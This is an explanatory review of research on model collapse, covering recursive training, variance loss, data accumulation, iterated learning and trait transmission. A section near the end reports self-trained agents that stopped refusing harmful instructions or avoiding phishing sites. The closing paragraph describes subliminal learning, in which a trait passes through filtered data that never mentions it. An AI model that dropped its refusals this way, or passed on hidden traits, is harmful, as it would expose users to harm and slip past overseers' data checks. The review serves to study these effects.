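Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeatedly training models on model outputs makes them worse. They call it early model collapse when a model loses the rare parts of the original data, and late model collapse when its outputs bear little resemblance to that data and often vary much less.

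The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens in its training data and predicted the next 64, and the next generation trained on these predictions. The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. Most of the later models' text was more probable according to the first model, but a growing minority was text the first model would never have produced.

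The software generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This probably removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have.

### Refitting a bell curve

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample misses parts of the distribution it came from, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, as a bell curve shows. The curve is defined by its mean and variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the first model has mean 0 and variance 1 and produces 100 numbers. The second model fits a bell curve to those numbers, produces 100 new ones for the third, and so on.

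The standard fit takes the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean. Numbers are always a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low by 1% on average. After *t* generations, the expected variance is:

E[σ²ₜ] = (99/100)ᵗ

After 100 generations it has fallen to about 37%.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias. The expected variance then stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. This can happen because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. If a number is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5, its expected value doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave it at 0.75 times its original value. With the corrected fit, the median variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, while a few runs with very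 large variance keep the average at 1. With the uncorrected fit, the median falls to about 13%.

As each run loses variety, the runs grow more different from one another. With the uncorrected fit, the average variance within a run and the variance of the runs' means always add up to the original variance of 1. After 100 generations, 37% of that variance remains within each run on average, and the other 63% is between runs. This form of collapse is therefore lock-in, in which each run narrows towards a single value determined by chance.

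*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) describes the same outcome for yes-or-no choices as in the coin-flip chains. If each model only copies the proportion it sees in the previous model's outputs, the chain eventually settles on one choice and stays there. For example, if the first assistant asks before sending 20% of emails, the chain has a 20% chance of ending with assistants that always ask and an 80% chance of ending with assistants that never ask.

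Their formulas also show how slowly sampling error removes common words. A word that appears once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that appears ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appears a hundred times is almost certain to survive. For bell curves, the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, so sampling error alone would take an extremely long time to remove anything common.

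### Replacing old data and adding to it

All these chains discard the old data at every generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. Before training the next model, they either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. When they replaced the old stories, errors on held-out stories grew at every generation, and by the eighth generation one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they kept both, errors stayed level or fell.

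Accumulation also gives later models more data, so a control experiment replaced the old data with model-written sets that grew to the same total size. The models still got worse, but more slowly. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces, which gradually stopped producing details such as glasses.

The effect of keeping old data can be calculated exactly for simple linear models, where each generation's random noise adds to the error of the next.

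| Training data for generation *i* | Noise added by generation *i* | Squared error after 100 generations, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only | 1 | 100 |
| Latest outputs only, in a set *i* times as large | 1/*i* | About 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1/*i*² | At most about 1.6 |

When data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, so it adds less noise. The total noise never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), however many generations follow. The early entries keep their influence, as they do for the agent that rereads its whole record. This lock-in is useful to developers because the early entries are human data.

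But a bounded error can still be permanent. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when it disappears for bell curves. In their setup, each round adds a batch of real and generated data to the pool, and the model can't tell the two apart. Let αₜ be the share of batch *t* that the model generated, *n*ₜ the size of the batch, and *N*ₜ₊₁ the size of the pool afterwards. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if:

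Σₜ (1 − αₜ) *n*ₜ / *N*ₜ₊₁ = ∞

The fresh real data in each batch makes up a share of all the data collected so far, and the sum of these shares has to grow without limit. If batches are equal in size, any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough, even 1%. That share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks very slowly. A share that falls like 1/ln *t* is enough, but one that falls like 1/√*t* isn't. With no new real data, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

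Convergence can be far too slow to be useful, though. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. If 90% is generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and if 99% is generated, about 10¹⁵ times. This may explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse. Those proportions may be enough in the limit, but not within any number of generations a developer could run. Discarding old data would also change the result.

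*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model has stable sources of its own.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers don't agree on what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented cases. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

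With the corrected fit, the bell curve's average error grows without limit because its mean wanders, not because its variance shrinks. The mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows by 0.01 every generation, which accounts for all of the unlimited growth.

Results also depend on whether researchers average over many runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, because a developer trains one sequence of large models and never sees the average. The same reasoning seems to apply to agents, since a user has only one agent.

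Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, which developers don't do in practice. They do consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) agree that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter, but they found faster damage in image generators. The models produced new pictures in early generations, but within several more generations they could only copy their training data.

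### A test of iterated learning

Sampling error makes separate runs drift apart, while convergence to a shared prior should bring them together. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two older open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on their own text for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages to train the next. They fine-tuned the original base model each time, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. This matches the theorem's condition that every learner starts with the same prior.

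Across five runs of each condition, a measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019, so the runs grew more alike. The text also became more regular. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter, and text from late generations used "wringed" instead of "wrung".

The main test measured compositional structure, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, sentences about different gifts would all name the giver first, then the object, then the recipient. The score is the correlation between how much sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in form. For LLaMA-2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

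Structure rises before it declines, which Guo and colleagues argue would not happen if collapse were only a loss of rare cases. Iterated learning offers a reason for the rise. Regular patterns are easier to learn than exceptions, so each generation passes them on more reliably. But the easiest language to learn would use one expression for everything. In 2015, Simon Kirby and colleagues showed that chains of learners end up with such languages unless someone needs to use them to communicate. Without that need, simplification first removes irregularities, then distinctions that carry meaning.

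Another possible explanation for the rise is that rare constructions are often irregular, so losing them could make the remaining text more systematic for a while. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started other chains from artificial text with no irregular forms. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This result best separates the two theories, but the rise of 0.02 is small compared with the differences of up to 0.04 between runs in the natural-text chains' final scores. The later fall is more convincing because accuracy on a separate test of new sentence combinations also fell.

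What the researchers selected between generations mattered a great deal:

| Text passed on | Structure score | Accuracy on new combinations | Regularity of verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Generation 10, everything | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Generation 10, random 70% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Generation 10, best 70% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

A larger LLaMA model chose the best passages by checking whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they contradicted themselves, and whether their meaning survived summarising. Random selection removed just as much text and made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the judging. A judge from another model family gave nearly the same result as the LLaMA judge. Guo and colleagues see this selection as a substitute for the need to communicate. The larger model's judgements also bring outside information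 into the loop at every generation.

The natural and artificial text started 0.11 apart on structure and ended 0.02 apart. The measure Perez and colleagues used for text chains gives a slope of about 0.18 and an attractor near 0.29. Two starting points can't show whether the relationship is linear, but they suggest that the loop has an attractor for structure.

Guo and colleagues interpret that attractor as the model's prior, though they didn't measure the prior separately. Some of the movement must come from the software. It sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power of 1.25 before rescaling. Suppose a model picks one of two words 70% of the time, and each generation learns its training text perfectly. Even without a prior, the more common word's share would rise to 74% after one generation and to more than 99.9% after ten. The software also left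 out the least likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the structure score after ten generations was 0.37, and at 0.5 it was 0.24. The end point, which concerns grammar rather than priorities, therefore reflects both the model's leanings and the software's settings.

### Why safety fell during self-training

Shao and colleagues, whose experiments with agent memories also found less cautious behaviour, tested models trained on tasks the models themselves had created. In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. In AgentGen, the model creates simulated environments and planning tasks. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by concentrating on its recent failures.

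All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models were less safe after training. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps, tested them on harmful requests every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. After its training, SEAgent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites.

Refusing a harmful request is a choice, so these results are closer to enacted values than grammar is. Three explanations are plausible.

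The models may have reverted to leanings they had before safety training. Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned from a huge amount of text, so further training might wear it away. This could explain the results for AgentGen and SEAgent, which started from safety-trained models. The explanation is less convincing for the Absolute-Zero models that started from base versions, which had little or no safety training to lose.

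Forgetting may also explain the safety loss, and Shao and colleagues call SEAgent's loss of caution "catastrophic forgetting". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes forgetting, in which training on new tasks interferes with what a model learned before, from model collapse, which comes from repeated training on a model's own data. By that distinction, the safety loss looks more like forgetting, because coding and planning exercises rarely require a model to refuse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting so broadly that it includes any change in a model's predictions after training on its own data. That definition can't separate the three explanations, since they all involve such a change.

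Finally, the reward may have taught the models to comply. A model rewarded for solving tasks gets no reward for refusing, and if it also learns from failures, a refusal may count as one. The training would then favour complying with any request, even one the model was otherwise inclined to refuse.

Forgetting and reward seem more likely than a return to a prior, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Training on human-written coding problems with the same reward would show whether it matters that the model wrote the tasks. Random rewards would show how much the reward contributes, and mixing in examples of refusals would test for forgetting. To test for a return to a prior, researchers could start with one very cautious model and one very compliant one and see whether both become moderately cautious.

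### When the prior itself moves

Rereading notes leaves an agent's prior as it was, but training can change it. The outcome depends on which weights each generation starts from. If *T* stands for training and *D*ₜ for the data that generation *t* produced, there are two possibilities:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*w*₀, *D*ₜ) when each generation restarts from the same base

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*w*ₜ, *D*ₜ) when each generation continues from the last

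Suppose an assistant's prior for how often it asks before sending an email is Beta(7,3), which has a mean of 70%. Its developer trains it on ten emails, two of which it should ask about. Its rate of asking falls to (7 + 2)/(10 + 10), or 45%. It then handles ten more emails, which become the next generation's training data.

If the developer restarts from the base model, the new model combines the original prior with an average of 4.5 emails where the assistant asked, so its expected rate is (7 + 4.5)/20, or 0.575. The expected rate is 0.64 in the next generation and 0.67 in the one after, and it approaches 0.7 as the effect of the first ten emails fades.

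If the developer continues from the trained model, the prior is now Beta(9,11), and the expected rate after the next ten emails is (9 + 4.5)/30, which is still 0.45. The average never returns to 0.7. Each run settles at its own level, as in the urn, because each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

Real training may give recent data more weight than this. If the second model gave its prior the weight of only ten observations at every generation, no matter how much it had already learned, its rate of asking would keep drifting until it always asked or never asked. Suresh and colleagues describe this yes-or-no collapse.

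Griffiths and Kalish's theorem therefore applies only to the first arrangement, which Guo and colleagues used, and only if training roughly follows Bayes' rule. Absolute-Zero keeps updating the same model, so even a steady decline in safety over 200 steps doesn't show which leanings the model started with.

Restarting from the same base model at every generation has a drawback for an agent's values, because a trait can then pass from one model to the next through text that never mentions it. Xie and Hu describe experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which researchers gave a model a liking for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a copy of the original model on that data. The copy came to like owls too, even though the researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different bases.
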